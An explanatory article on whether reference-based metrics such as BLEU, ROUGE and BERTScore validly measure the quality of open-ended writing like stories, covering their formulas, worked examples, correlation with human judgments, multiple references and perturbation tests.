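# Do reference-based metrics measure the quality of open-ended writing? Their validity and their correlation with human preference

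## How reference-based metrics work and what validity means

A reference-based metric is a formula or model that scores a text by its similarity to one or more references, which are texts chosen in advance as good responses to the same prompt. Researchers designed the two best-known metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, for machine translation and summarization respectively. Others later applied them to open-ended generation, such as writing stories, essays and long answers, where many good responses to the same prompt can share little wording or content. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on automatic story generation and found that most of it relied on BLEU and ROUGE.

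Suppose two systems (each a model with its settings) write stories for the same hundred prompts, and a human writer's story for each prompt serves as the reference. One system gets a BLEU score of 0.03 and the other 0.02. Whether the higher score is evidence of better stories depends on what BLEU computes and how closely that relates to story quality.

### From translation to stories

Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 as a substitute for human assessment of translations, which was slow and expensive. An automatic score lets developers test a system after every change. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) describes both this advantage and BLEU's faults.

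The method suits translation because the source sentence determines what the translation must mean. Two competent translators will use many of the same words, and extra references can cover some of the variation between them. The Chinese and Arabic test sets in Banerjee and Lavie's paper had four reference translations for every sentence. Chin-Yew Lin's ROUGE (2004) applied the same idea to summaries. The source document limits what a summary can contain, so a summary that shares little with a good reference has probably left out something important.

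BLEU agrees fairly well with human opinion in machine translation, the task it was designed for. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compared systems' BLEU scores with human scores for translations into English from seven languages, using data from the 2018 round of WMT, an annual contest of translation systems. The correlations ranged from 0.657 for Turkish, which had only five systems, to 0.986 for Estonian, which had 14 (a value of 1 would be perfect agreement).

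A story prompt determines much less of the text. One prompt in HANNA, Chhun and colleagues' story dataset, describes an afterlife where the dead must fight every insect and animal they killed, and its hero is a former exterminator. Two good writers could write stories from this prompt that share almost no phrases.

### BLEU

BLEU works on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, it takes the n-grams of the candidate (the text under evaluation) and computes the share that also occur in a reference. This share is the n-gram precision. Plain counting would be easy to fool: a candidate made up of the single word "the", repeated twenty times, would have perfect one-word precision against almost any English reference. BLEU therefore clips the counts. An n-gram *g* earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference or, with several references, in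 whichever reference has the most of it:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g),\ \max_j \text{count}_{\text{ref}_j}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

The four precisions then go into a geometric mean, usually with equal weights $w_n = 1/4$. Since precision alone would favour very short candidates that contain only safe words, a brevity penalty BP multiplies the result:

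$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)$$

Here *c* is the length of the candidate and *r* the length of the reference closest to it in length. A candidate at least as long as that reference has a BP of 1, so it loses nothing.

A pair of sentences from Banerjee and Lavie shows how BLEU is calculated. The candidate is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience". All six words of the candidate match, as do four of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these precisions is 0.60. Because the candidate is one word shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies this mean by a brevity penalty of 0.85. Leaving out one adverb therefore lowers the score from 1 to 0.51.

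Now take "the audience heard a speech from the president" as the candidate. It describes the same event but shares no three-word run with the reference. A geometric mean is zero if any factor is zero, so the BLEU score is exactly 0. For this reason, Banerjee and Lavie warn that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless. IBM's team intended the metric for whole test sets, where it adds up the matches across all the texts before dividing, and zeros are rare. People who apply BLEU to single texts usually smooth it by replacing zero counts with a small value. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *BLEUBERI* when they scored individual chatbot answers.

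### ROUGE-L and the other overlap metrics

ROUGE is a family of metrics. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared single words and word pairs much as BLEU does, but they divide by the number in the reference instead of the number in the candidate. That makes them measures of recall: how much of the reference turns up in the candidate. ROUGE-L drops fixed-length runs and uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words between them. For a reference $x$ and a candidate $\hat{x}$:

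$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(x,\hat{x})}{|x|}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(x,\hat{x})}{|\hat{x}|}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and $\beta = 1$ weights them equally. With $\beta = 1$, the sentence about the president that lacks "then" scores 0.92, far above its BLEU score, because a subsequence can skip words. The reworded sentence scores 0.27 because its longest common subsequence with the reference is only two words long.

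BLEU does not measure recall and compensates only with a brevity penalty. Banerjee and Lavie found this inadequate even in translation. Across seven Chinese-to-English systems, simple one-word recall had a correlation of 0.941 with human scores, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. Their own metric, METEOR, matches words one to one, counts shared stems and synonyms as matches, gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and deducts points when the matches are scattered across many separate pieces. Maja Popović's chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words, so "run" and "running" partly match. All of these are overlap metrics, meaning that their scores depend on the words, or sequences of words or characters, that the two texts share.

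### BERTScore and the embedding-based metrics

Overlap metrics make predictable errors on paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". The first candidate shares the consecutive words "people like" with the reference, while the second shares only "cars".

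Their remedy, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of words. A language model such as BERT turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding words as well as on the token itself. "Bank" beside "river" therefore gets a different vector from "bank" beside "loan". The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which reduces to a simple product when all the vectors have length 1. Each token in the reference is then paired with the most similar token in the candidate, and the average of these similarities is the recall. The same operation in the other direction gives the precision. With $u_1, \dots, u_m$ for the vectors of the reference's tokens and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ for those of the candidate's:

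$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\,(u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{i}\,(u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The matching is greedy, so each token is matched to the most similar token in the other text, even if that token has already been matched. Word order affects the score only through the embeddings. An optional weight makes rare words count more than common ones.

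Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because they fill only a small part of the possible range from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired a million random sentences with other random sentences, took the average score *b* of these unrelated pairs as a baseline, and replaced each score *s* with $(s-b)/(1-b)$. The rescaled score usually falls between 0 and 1. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems.

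BERTScore and MoverScore are both embedding-based metrics. *MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) replaces BERTScore's greedy matching with earth mover's distance, the smallest total distance that one text's embeddings must move to match the other's. BARTScore instead uses the log probability that BART, a pretrained language model, assigns to one text given the other.

Every metric described so far was first tested on tasks where the input determines most of the content. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists the original tasks for a range of metrics: translation for BLEU and METEOR; summarization for ROUGE; translation, image captioning and paraphrase for BERTScore; and summarization, translation and data-to-text generation for BARTScore. The good correlations in the original papers come from those tasks, so they don't show that the metrics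 are valid for stories.

### Scores without a reference

Reference-free metrics score a text from the text alone or with its prompt. The simplest count length or repetition. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. It needs no training for the task, but Oliva and colleagues report that its scores shift with the wording of the prompt and can favour long answers. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score texts, mainly for use in training other models. According to *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it typically needs thousands of human labels. Some metrics can be used with or without a reference. An LLM judge can be shown one, and BARTScore can use either a reference or the source text.

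### How people judge the texts

To find out whether any of these scores follow quality, researchers compare them with human judgments, which usually take one of two forms.

The older form of human judgment is a rating on a scale. Banerjee and Lavie used translation data in which two judges scored each sentence from one to five for adequacy (whether it conveys the meaning) and from one to five for fluency, and they averaged the four scores. Chhun and colleagues had three paid online workers rate each of 1,056 stories from one to five on six criteria: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. They chose ratings because ranking the outputs of so many systems would have been tedious. To calibrate their ratings, the workers also saw the human story for the prompt, which the metrics used as their reference.

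The published ratings for the exterminator prompt show how metric scores and human ratings can disagree. Averaged over all raters and criteria, one machine story got 3.2 points and another 2.2. ROUGE-1 (0.33 against 0.24) and BERTScore (0.52 against 0.50) ranked them in the same order, while BLEU was 0.01 for both. The human story is the reference, so it scores a perfect 1.00 on all three metrics, but its average rating was only 3.0, slightly below that of the better machine story. Three raters are too few to settle which story is better, and over the whole dataset the human stories averaged 3.76 points against 2.73 for the best system. Still, a reference-based metric of this type can never rank a candidate above its reference, even if the candidate is better.

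The other form is a choice between two texts. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a request, receive answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. Chang and colleagues took 900 such comparisons and treated the answer with the higher BLEU score as the metric's pick. A choice is easier to make than a rating, since nobody has to decide what a 3 means. It also carries less information, because it doesn't show how much better the preferred text is or whether either text is good. Ryan and colleagues also use cruder signals from products in use, such as a thumbs-up or a programmer's acceptance of a suggested edit.

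### Reliability, criterion validity and construct validity

A metric can work in several senses, and psychologists who design tests have long had separate terms for them. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies these terms to text metrics and draws a running comparison with an essay exam that tests how well students know a language.

Reliability is how far a rating would come out the same if the rating were repeated with other raters. If one examiner gives an essay 80 points and the next gives it 55, the exam has low reliability, and a student's mark depends partly on luck. Classical test theory writes an observed score as $X = T + E$, a true score plus a random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true scores:

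$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

A value of 1 means no random error, and 0 means nothing else.

Criterion validity is the extent to which a measure agrees with an accepted standard. Suppose the school's accepted standard is a long interview with trained examiners, which it cannot afford to give everyone. The essay exam has criterion validity if the same students do well in the exam and in the interview.

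Construct validity is whether a measure captures the quality it is meant to capture, rather than something correlated with it. Suppose the essay topic in a language exam is chemistry, and the marking scheme gives points for technical knowledge. If the students who know the most chemistry have also studied the language longest, the marks will agree with the interviews. But the exam still partly measures knowledge of chemistry, so a chemist who barely speaks the language could pass.

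BLEU and ROUGE are formulas, so they return the same score each time for the same text, which makes them more consistent than human raters and many LLM judges. Xiao and colleagues point to a second source of random error, the choice of test examples, which affects formulas too. If one system scores 0.39 and another 0.42, a different set of prompts might reverse the order. The same could well be true of the two systems in the opening example, which scored 0.03 and 0.02.

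Most of the evidence concerns criterion validity. Ryan and colleagues describe correlation with human labels as the most widely used criterion in research on language technology. Random error in either the metric or the human ratings weakens this correlation. In theory, the correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so if human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a metric with no random error cannot correlate with them at more than about 0.71. A low correlation can therefore be partly due to random error in the human ratings.

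Construct validity is harder to test because nobody can observe quality directly and check a score against it. Xiao and colleagues recommend examining how ratings correlate. Different raters' scores for the coherence of the same texts should correlate strongly, and one rater's scores for coherence and relevance should correlate less. If all of a rater's scores rise and fall together, they may mostly reflect whether that rater liked the text. Ryan and colleagues alter the texts instead. They measure a metric's sensitivity as the share of damaged texts whose scores fall, and its stability as one minus the average change in score when they reword a text without making it worse.

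Reference-based metrics have trouble with the second of these tests, because rewording a story changes its overlap with the reference even if no reader would think the story any worse, as happened with the sentences about the president. Ryan and colleagues treat human ratings as another attempt to approximate quality, so those ratings need the same scrutiny. If raters prefer longer stories, a metric that rises with length will correlate better with their ratings, which will make its criterion validity look higher.

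## Why overlap with a reference says little about an open-ended text

Suppose the reference is this sentence from a story: "The old man buried his dog under the apple tree." The table shows how four other sentences score against it, with capitals and punctuation ignored. A comes from a different story. B rearranges the reference's words into nonsense. C describes the same event in other words, and D describes an unrelated event.

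| Candidate | Single-word F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Every night Mara set a plate for her missing son. | 0 | 0 |
| B. The apple tree buried the old man under his dog. | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C. Beneath the apple tree, an elderly man laid his dog to rest. | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| D. The girl hid his letter under the bed. | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Single-word F1 combines precision and recall. A scores 0 because it shares no word with the reference, while B gets a perfect score because it has the same ten words. ROUGE-L also depends on word order, and B's score falls by half because its longest common subsequence with the reference ("the old man his dog") has only five words.

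D also scores higher than C on ROUGE-L. Each has a four-word common subsequence with the reference, but D's four words ("the", "his", "under", "the") make up half of its sentence, while C's make up a third of a longer one. All four candidates score 0 on unsmoothed BLEU because none shares four consecutive words with the reference.

Real stories are longer, so they almost never score exactly 0, and few systems would write B. But the causes of these scores also affect long texts, and fixing one cause can leave the others in place.

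### Many good answers to one prompt

Chatbot researchers call the first cause the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a caller who reports a break-in to an emergency line. The reference reply asks when the break-in happened. Asking whether anyone is hurt, or promising to send someone right away, would be at least as good, but neither means the same as the reference.

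Stories differ from translations in how much the content of good answers can vary, not in how many good answers there are. *HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) describes a tool for compactly encoding very large sets of correct translations and reports that ordinary sentences have billions of them. All of those translations mean the same thing, while two good stories for the same prompt may have no events in common.

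Readers like more than one story for the same prompt. *StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to other users' prompts. It kept prompts that had at least one story with 50 or more upvotes and at least one with none. There were roughly 10,450 such prompts and about 18,100 stories with 50 or more upvotes, or 1.7 per prompt. A test with one reference per prompt would have to use one of these popular stories as the reference and mark the others down for differing from it.

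The reference is in effect a random draw from the texts that a competent writer might have produced. If $p(r)$ is the probability that the writer produces text $r$, the expected score of a candidate $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}(y)] = \sum_{r} p(r)\,\text{sim}(y, r)$$

This is a measure of how typical $y$ is of what people write for the prompt. Quality comes into it only so far as good texts are also typical ones. A story that few people would have thought of gets a low expected score, however good it is. Averaging over many prompts evens out the luck of the draw, but it doesn't remove the advantage of the typical text. (If better systems also happen to write more typical text, the averages may still rank the systems correctly, so a metric that is useless for single stories might not be useless for comparing systems.)

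Gupta and colleagues found this bias when they scored human replies alongside those of four chatbots of the time, using everyday conversations with one reference reply each. On a version of BLEU that uses single words and word pairs, the human replies scored 0.051, below three of the four chatbots, the best of which scored 0.066. ROUGE-L also ranked the human replies below the same three. The researchers attribute this to chatbots' tendency to give dull replies made of common words, such as "I don't know", which have a fair chance of matching something in any reference.

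A text can even lose points for being better than its reference. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, compared three English-to-German translation systems. Human raters gave them 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8 points out of 100 for accuracy. Their BLEU scores, also out of 100, were 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, so BLEU ranked the system that people rated lowest first. The two systems with the higher human ratings produced more natural German. The professional reference translations kept much of the word order and phrasing of the English source, a habit known as translationese, so the stiffer system matched them better. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, a follow-up from the same year, reports that a system tuned on ordinary BLEU translated the saying "Tomorrow's a different beast" word for word.

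### How much human writers differ, task by task

In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's texts for the same input differ, using three distances between pairs of texts, each between 0 and 1. Lexical distance is the share of words that have no match in the other text. Syntactic distance is the same calculation on pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. Semantic distance is the cosine distance between embeddings of the two texts. They published the results as plots, which the last three columns below describe in words.

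| Task | Inputs | Human texts per input | Wording | Sentence structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to German | 500 | 10 | low | low | low |
| Simplifying a sentence | 2,000 | 10 | low | low, but above translation | low |
| Stories | 759 | 5 to 92 | nearer to dialogue | low | nearer to dialogue |
| Dialogue | 1,028 | 5 | highest | highest | highest |

Replies in a conversation vary more than stories, probably in part because of how the data were collected. The people who wrote the dialogue replies often wrote several for the same conversation and could make sure that they differed, while the Reddit writers could read each other's stories first. One prompt told everyone to set their story in the same world. Length also matters, because two eight-word replies can easily have no words in common, while two stories of several hundred words are bound to share "the",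 "and" and "was" many times. The lexical distance between stories therefore understates how different they are.

Another comparison in the same paper is more useful for choosing a metric. Giulianelli and colleagues split the human texts for each input into two groups and checked how similar the groups were. In translation and simplification, the groups agreed more on meaning than on form, but in stories they agreed more on surface form and basic sentence structure than on content. Overlap metrics measure form. A metric that handles paraphrase can detect the meaning that translations share despite their different wording. Stories are similar in form mostly because they draw on the same common English words and structures, and they may have no shared meaning for a metric to detect.

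### What the matching words are

Even in translation, much of the overlap consists of stock phrases. Freitag and colleagues listed the four-word sequences (counting punctuation marks as words) that the top English-to-German system of 2019 most often shared with the standard references. The most frequent was the German for ", he said." with 28 matches, and the next was a variant of it. In *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added paraphrased references to a test of translations into English and counted the single words that matched for the first time. Apart from punctuation, the most common were "a", "of", "to" and "in".

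Names and the prompt also create overlap between stories. Nearly every story that follows the HANNA prompt about the exterminator in the afterlife will contain words like "insects" and "dead", whether the story is good or bad. Matches on those words are some evidence that a story is on topic, which is useful when evaluating a weak system, but they don't show which of two on-topic stories is better. Giving rare words more weight, as BERTScore optionally does, reduces the influence of "the" and "of" but increases that of names, even though a shared character name has no bearing on how well either story is written.

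### Length

If a candidate has $c$ words, the reference has $r$ and they share $m$, single-word F1 is $2m/(c+r)$. Since $m$ can't exceed the length of the shorter text, a difference in length alone limits the score. Chen and colleagues kept stories of 200 to 800 words. If an 800-word story contained every word of a 200-word reference, its F1 could still be no higher than 0.40. For a 200-word story and an 800-word reference, BLEU's brevity penalty of $e^{1-4}$ caps the score at about 0.05. Adding a sentence to a story can raise its recall by creating new matches, but can never lower it. These effects are small in translation because translations of the same sentence have similar lengths, but stories written from the same prompt can differ much more in length.

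The effect also appears in embedding-based scores. Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *What Comes Next?*, had 32 systems continue 900 children's books by one page, with an illustration, narration and a spoken line. The reference narrations averaged about 107 characters, while the strongest language models wrote more than 200. Over 28,191 narrations, BERTScore fell as length rose, with a correlation of −0.389, while the average score from three LLM judges rose slightly with length (0.104). Hyeon and colleagues think that many of the longer narrations were too wordy for a children's book. If so, BERTScore penalized a real fault, but it would have penalized a good long page in the same way.

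### Order, causality and consistency

If a 250-word candidate is identical to its reference except that "before" replaces "after" in one place, two events happen in the wrong order, but the single-word overlap is still 249 out of 250 and the BLEU score is 0.99. Swapping two whole sentences keeps every single-word match and breaks only the multi-word matches that cross a sentence boundary. These examples favour the metric because the candidate nearly copies the reference. Normally the candidate tells a different story, so the correct "after" would have had no counterpart to match, and the mistake lowers the score little or not at all.

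Contradictions between distant passages are even harder to detect by measuring overlap with a reference. If a character dies on page one and is alive on page nine, a reader has to compare the two pages to notice. Neither BLEU nor ROUGE has a term that compares one part of the candidate with another.

In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether metrics detect faults of this kind. They damaged human-written stories by swapping cause and effect, reversing events, or inserting a "not". Most of the metrics they tested detected unrelated words and repeated sentences but failed to detect inconsistency and wrong order. Several of those metrics use no reference, so this result alone doesn't show how badly BLEU does, and the arithmetic above is a better argument against overlap metrics.

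### What embeddings repair

BERTScore would give sentence C, the retelling of the dog's burial, a much fairer score than ROUGE-L does. "Elderly" is close to "old" and "beneath" is close to "under", so most words of the reference find a near match. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) has a translation example that shows how much the scores of word-overlap metrics and BERTScore can differ. The reference is "The apple is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved", and the candidate is "My favorite fruit is apple, while hers beloved is banana". BLEU gives the candidate 0.014 and BERTScore gives it 0.923.

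Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would correctly give sentence A, about Mara and her missing son, a low score against the reference about the old man and his dog, because A means something else. A better embedding model would only measure that difference more precisely. The dialogue data also suggest that matching meaning instead of words is not enough. With one reference, both of the embedding-based metrics that Gupta and colleagues used to compare whole systems scored the human replies below three of the four chatbots, as the overlap metrics had. These embedding-based metrics were older than BERTScore but had the same aim.

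Two practical problems come on top of this. The first is the narrow range of raw BERTScores: in a text of any length, nearly every token finds a fairly similar partner. In the children's book test, the 32 systems had BERTScores between 0.802 and 0.908, and all but one of them were at 0.868 or above. The LLM judges' scores for the same narrations ran from 3.3 to 9.4 out of 10. Some comparisons from Hyeon and colleagues:

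| System that wrote the narration | BERTScore | LLM judges (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.882 | 9.4 |
| MMaDA | 0.873 | 4.5 |
| Dynin-Omni | 0.908 | 6.2 |

The judges' scores for GPT-5.4 and MMaDA differ by almost five points, but their BERTScores differ by only 0.009, and the system with the highest BERTScore is middling in the judges' scores. The judges are automatic too, but in a small check their ranking of the systems' narrations agreed well with that of human raters (a rank correlation of 0.86). The task also suited reference-based metrics better than free story writing does, because every system received a description of what should happen on the next page.

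The second problem is input length. BERT and RoBERTa, the models that BERTScore usually runs on, accept at most 512 tokens, and the standard software cuts off the rest. English text has about 1.3 tokens per word, so the limit is roughly 390 words. The popular stories in Chen and colleagues' data average about 490 words, so BERTScore would leave out the last hundred words of a typical one, including the ending. When Chen and colleagues asked paid readers to comment on the aspects of a story they felt surest about, the ending drew more comments than any other aspect. A model that accepts longer input removes this limit but doesn't solve the problem with Mara.

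### More references, or more varied ones

The standard reply is that one reference was never enough. *RADE* (2023), a paper on judging chatbots, names two ways round the one-to-many problem: collecting several references, or doing without one. With a set of references $R$, the usual rule is to score the candidate against whichever is closest:

$$\text{score}(y, R) = \max_{r \in R}\ \text{sim}(y, r)$$

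When there are several references, the candidate has to resemble only one of them. Gupta and colleagues paid people to write four more replies for each conversation in their test set. In one example, a diner asks for the check and the chatbot answers "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you". Human raters gave this reply full marks. The original reference asked how everything had been. The chatbot's BLEU score for words and word pairs was 0.03 against that reference alone and 0.33 against all five.

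Over 500 rated replies, the correlation of that BLEU score with human ratings rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and all eleven metric variants improved. The human replies also rose to first place on the overlap metrics, with 0.164 against 0.106 for the best chatbot. But on the two embedding-based metrics, one chatbot still scored slightly higher than the human replies.

Even in translation, the task where references work best, results are less uniform than one might expect. Freitag and colleagues ranked 22 systems by BLEU and compared that ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings order every pair alike. τ was 0.72 with the official reference, 0.76 with a second professional translation, and 0.75 with both. Both translators had written translationese, so the second reference added little new.

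It did help to ask linguists to reword the official reference as much as possible without changing its meaning. That single paraphrased reference gave 0.79 and cut the BLEU score of the system that people ranked first from 43.6 to 15.1. The metric became more accurate even though it found far fewer matches. The four-word sequences that still matched (counting punctuation) were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" instead of ", he said."

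Bawden and colleagues used automatically generated paraphrases as extra references. Adding five raised BLEU's correlation with human scores for systems by only about 0.02 on average, and using 10 or 20 brought no further gain. They also had two people write maximally different paraphrases for 500 sentences. These improved BLEU's ranking of two translations in 8.3% of comparisons and worsened it in 6.5%, since an extra reference can match a bad translation as well as a good one.

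Tang and colleagues got larger gains with a newer language model, which they instructed to vary the word order, sentence structure, tone and formality of each reference. In Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU's correlation (τ) with human scores for individual sentences rose from 0.145 to 0.194, and BERTScore's rose from 0.316 to 0.342. Most metrics also improved on summaries and image captions. The benefit grew with the number of references but levelled off, and they suggest that using more than 20 may not be worthwhile. The size of the benefit differed across these experiments, but in each of them the variety of the references mattered more than their number.

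A handful of references can cover much of the variation in translation because the billions of correct translations are combinations of a few local choices. In Giulianelli and colleagues' data, ten translators produced six different versions of "reacted cautiously". If a sentence had ten such phrases with six versions each, it would have about 60 million correct translations, but the references would only have to cover 60 phrases. BLEU can match one phrase to one reference and the next phrase to another, so no single reference has to match the whole sentence.

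Choices in a story are not local in this way. If the dog lives, everything after the first line is different. Paraphrased references don't help, because they are designed to keep the original's plot. In a trial on translation references, Tang and colleagues' instructions produced paraphrases with an average cosine distance of only 0.049 from one another. Twenty paraphrases of the sentence about the old man would give C a fair score but leave A's score unchanged.

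So the extra references would have to be new stories, and the number needed grows with the number of good plots. As a rough model, suppose that a prompt allows $N$ equally likely plots and that a candidate gets a fair score only if one of $k$ references happens to share its plot. The probability of that is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}$$

For a 90% chance of covering a given plot, $k$ has to be about $2.3N$. With 10 plots, 22 references are enough. But four independent choices (such as hero, setting, conflict and ending) with five good options each make 625 plots, which would take about 1,440 references for a single prompt. Twenty references would cover a given plot only 3% of the time. The model ignores that stories with different plots can partly resemble each other, which lowers the number of references needed, and that real writers favor obvious plots, which raises the number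 needed to cover original ones. Either way, collecting enough references soon becomes too expensive. The Reddit prompts in Giulianelli and colleagues' study had between 5 and 92 human stories each, all written without pay.

Some evidence suggests that a handful of references is enough. Gupta and colleagues found that the correlation with human ratings rose sharply up to three to five references and levelled off at around eight, and they concluded that four to eight cover the range of replies well enough. The right number depends on the context, they note, since "Would you like to dance?" allows fewer replies than "What did you do yesterday?". But the correlations were still low when they levelled off. With five references, none of their metrics got above 0.30. If eight replies covered the good answers, similarity to the nearest one should correlate much more strongly with human ratings. The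 correlation may have levelled off only because a ninth reference was about as unlikely as the eighth to resemble the chatbot's reply.

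## Controlled tests with nonsense answers and damaged texts

Controlled tests use deliberately bad texts, which are easy to write even though nobody can list all the good answers to an open question. Researchers build a pair of texts in which one is plainly worse, such as a story and the same story with its sentences shuffled, and check whether the metric gives the worse text a lower score. Most of these tests need no human ratings, because researchers already know which text is worse from how they built the pair.

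### Nonsense answers to real questions

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) ran such a test on ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One question asks why almost all boats are white. A public leaderboard scored each system's answer by its highest ROUGE-L against any of the human answers. Each question has about twelve human answers, more than the four to eight references that Gupta and colleagues thought sufficient for dialogue.

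Krishna and colleagues built the system at the top of this leaderboard, then scored two kinds of text that don't answer the question: the question itself, copied five times, and a human answer to a different question, drawn at random from the training data. The scores below are for the validation questions, on a scale of 0 to 100. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that look up Wikipedia passages before answering.

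| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Closest pair of human answers | 26.2 |

The copied question scored higher than both earlier systems, and the random answer matched RAG's score. An off-topic answer scored only ten points lower than the best match between two people's answers to the same question.

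Copying the question several times can raise ROUGE-L because the metric is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. If the question is "Why are almost all boats white" and the reference is "White paint keeps boats cool because all other colors are hotter", the two share four words, but in opposite order. One copy of the question therefore has a longest common subsequence of one word and an F1 score of 0.12. With five copies, the subsequence can include "white" from the first copy, "boats" from the second, "all" from the third and "are" from the fourth. The score rises to 0.20, although the extra copies add no information. A random answer matches the reference through common words and the forum's usual style. In one of Krishna and colleagues' examples, an answer about fast lanes and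 slow lanes scored 19.4 on a question about shielding electronics, while a human answer to that question scored 18.6.

The new system also ranks above the longest human answer in the table. To check this, Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers a question with both answers, in random order, and asked which answered it better. In 203 judgments, the volunteers chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and called the rest ties. They said afterwards that both answers were often fluent but one eventually drifted off topic.

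Two details of the set-up lower the human score somewhat. Reddit users can read the answers already posted and may avoid repeating them, and the longest human answer had one fewer reference because it could not be compared with itself. The volunteers, mostly computer science students, also found many of the topics unfamiliar. These effects are far too small to explain a preference of almost five to one for the lower-scoring text.

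Part of the system's score came from length. Cutting its answers, which averaged 187 tokens, to their first tenth lowered ROUGE-L from 24.4 to 17.4, and repeating that tenth ten times raised it only to 18.2. But length can't explain all of the system's lead over earlier systems, because its answers still scored 22.2 when cut to 56 tokens.

In another control, Krishna and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia passages their system had retrieved with random ones. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers also showed only a slight preference, with 40% preferring the answers written with relevant passages and 33% those written with random ones. Since ROUGE-L was consistent with the volunteers' judgments here, the result shows a flaw in the system, which was ignoring its sources, rather than in the metric. It is still a warning about leaderboards, where a rising score had looked like progress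 in using retrieved documents.

### Damage in one respect at a time

Perturbation studies start from a good text and introduce a single kind of error, to test whether a metric detects it. A nonsense answer has many faults at once, so its score doesn't show which of them the metric can detect.

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, wrote 34 templates for such changes and applied them to 25 metrics across six tasks, including translation, summarization and dialogue but not stories. Some templates damage the text, for example by inserting "not", changing a name or shuffling sentences. Others should make no difference, such as turning "2 hours" into "two hours". Fifteen annotators judged how much each type of change alters a text, from 0 to 10. With both scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the deviation of a metric $f$ from the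 human judgments $h$ is

$$s = \big(h(\hat{p}) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat{p}) - f(p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the original text and $\hat{p}$ the altered one. If people take off 0.8 for a reversed meaning and the metric takes off 0.05, then $s$ is −0.75. A metric therefore gets no credit for a drop that is far too small.

In translation, scores from BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT (a metric trained on human ratings) differed substantially from annotators' scores when texts had inserted negations, antonyms, or changed names and numbers. In summarization, most metrics were insensitive to reordered sentences, repeated sentences, and pronouns with no clear referent. No dialogue metric properly handled an all-purpose reply such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?". BERTScore did poorly on jumbled words, while BLEURT and MoverScore did well. But BERTScore, like the annotators, didn't give lower scores to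 alternative correct references.

Overlap metrics have trouble with negation. If the reference is "It will rain on Monday", the false forecast "It will not rain on Monday" has a single-word F1 of 0.91, because it keeps every word of the reference and adds only one. The roughly correct forecast "It will pour on Monday" has an F1 of only 0.80, because it replaces "rain" with a word that isn't in the reference.

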